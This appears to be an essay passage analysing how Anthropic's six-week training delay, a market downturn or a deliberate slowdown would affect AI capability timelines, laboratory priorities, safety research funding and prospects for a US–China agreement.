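### Why Anthropic's six-week delay costs only days

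In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7 percent of the postponement. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms while they wait, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. They can also use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments or reinforcement learning, or to serve customers. A funding shortfall across the industry would leave every laboratory with fewer chips for all of this work, possibly for years.

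Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this rule were permanent, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The wait causes a longer delay than the postponed training run because it slows the research itself.

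A funding shortfall would slow research too, but it would push laboratories to use their best models for research immediately, since those models could help them do more with fewer chips. Lorica notes that limits on pretraining would create a similar problem, because laboratories would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the extra time to find better training methods.

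### Would laboratories turn to products?

A market downturn might change what researchers work on as well as how many chips they have. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay responding to *AI 2027*, argues that investors in a bear market would demand profits, so laboratories would move staff and compute from research on general AI to products such as customer service agents or a chatbot with advertisements. It predicts that progress would slow because those products need different skills from AI research, and because revenue grows more slowly than investment.

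This argument has weakened since the essay appeared. It assumes that nobody can make money on the way to building an AI researcher, but laboratories now sell coding agents that can do much of the same work. A laboratory under pressure to earn more could keep improving those agents and use them for its own research. The argument is stronger for experiments that might pay off in five years, and for very large training runs whose results customers might not pay for.

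Readers of the essay also objected that research at Google, Meta and other rich companies could continue even if independent laboratories had to shrink. That would limit the damage to frontier research, though those companies' shareholders might also want cash. One reader thought that the United States and China would both use public money to keep competing, which would probably save a few projects but not the whole industry.

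Some people think a crash would delay AI substantially because investment pays for both chips and people. Fewer students and engineers might enter the field after a crash, which would slow algorithmic progress for years. Others reply that a crash in share prices need not reduce investment much, and that compute already on order would give laboratories time to make new advances and attract investors again. That reply is less convincing now that hyperscalers no longer pay for almost everything themselves.

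If customers wanted less AI and bankrupt neoclouds sold their chips, compute could also become cheap enough for universities and small companies to run experiments that only large laboratories can afford today. They might find methods that need less compute, so a crash that slowed the largest training runs could still speed up research on alternatives.

### More time for safety, possibly less money

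Slower frontier development would give safety researchers more time to understand each generation of models before the next arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that laboratories should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, of many years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A two-year funding shortfall would contribute little to a delay that long, especially if laboratories caught up afterwards.

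The timing of the slowdown would matter too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* focuses on a critical window of capabilities, in which work to reduce risks achieves the most. Models in that window would be capable enough for researchers to study dangerous behaviour directly, but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments could try to slow AI down during that window, but a market downturn would come whenever investors lost confidence, which might be too early or too late to help.

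A deliberate slowdown could also spare safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting only the compute that laboratories use to make models more capable, so that the rest could go to safety. In a funding shortfall, managers would choose what to cut, and safety research could lose staff and chips along with other long-term research because it brings in little revenue directly. Managers would have more reason to protect work that customers or regulators demand, such as preventing misuse and testing models before release.

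Researchers outside the laboratories depend partly on donors whose wealth is in AI shares. Anthropic's matching donations, if they consist of shares, would lose value if the company's share price fell, though how much of them will go to AI safety isn't known. Foundations that had already sold their shares could keep making grants and would find it easier to hire, since laboratories would compete less for the same people.

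A funding shortfall could make political action on AI either less or more likely. After a crash, many people might decide that AI had been hype and stop listening to warnings about it, even while models kept improving. But companies short of money would have less to spend on lobbying, and their governments might feel less pressure to race. One reader of *Finance and AI Timelines* thought such a pause could give campaigners an opening to seek an agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would need to be reached before funding returned, because laboratories could then apply their backlog of ideas to much cheaper chips, and progress might for a time be faster than before the crash.
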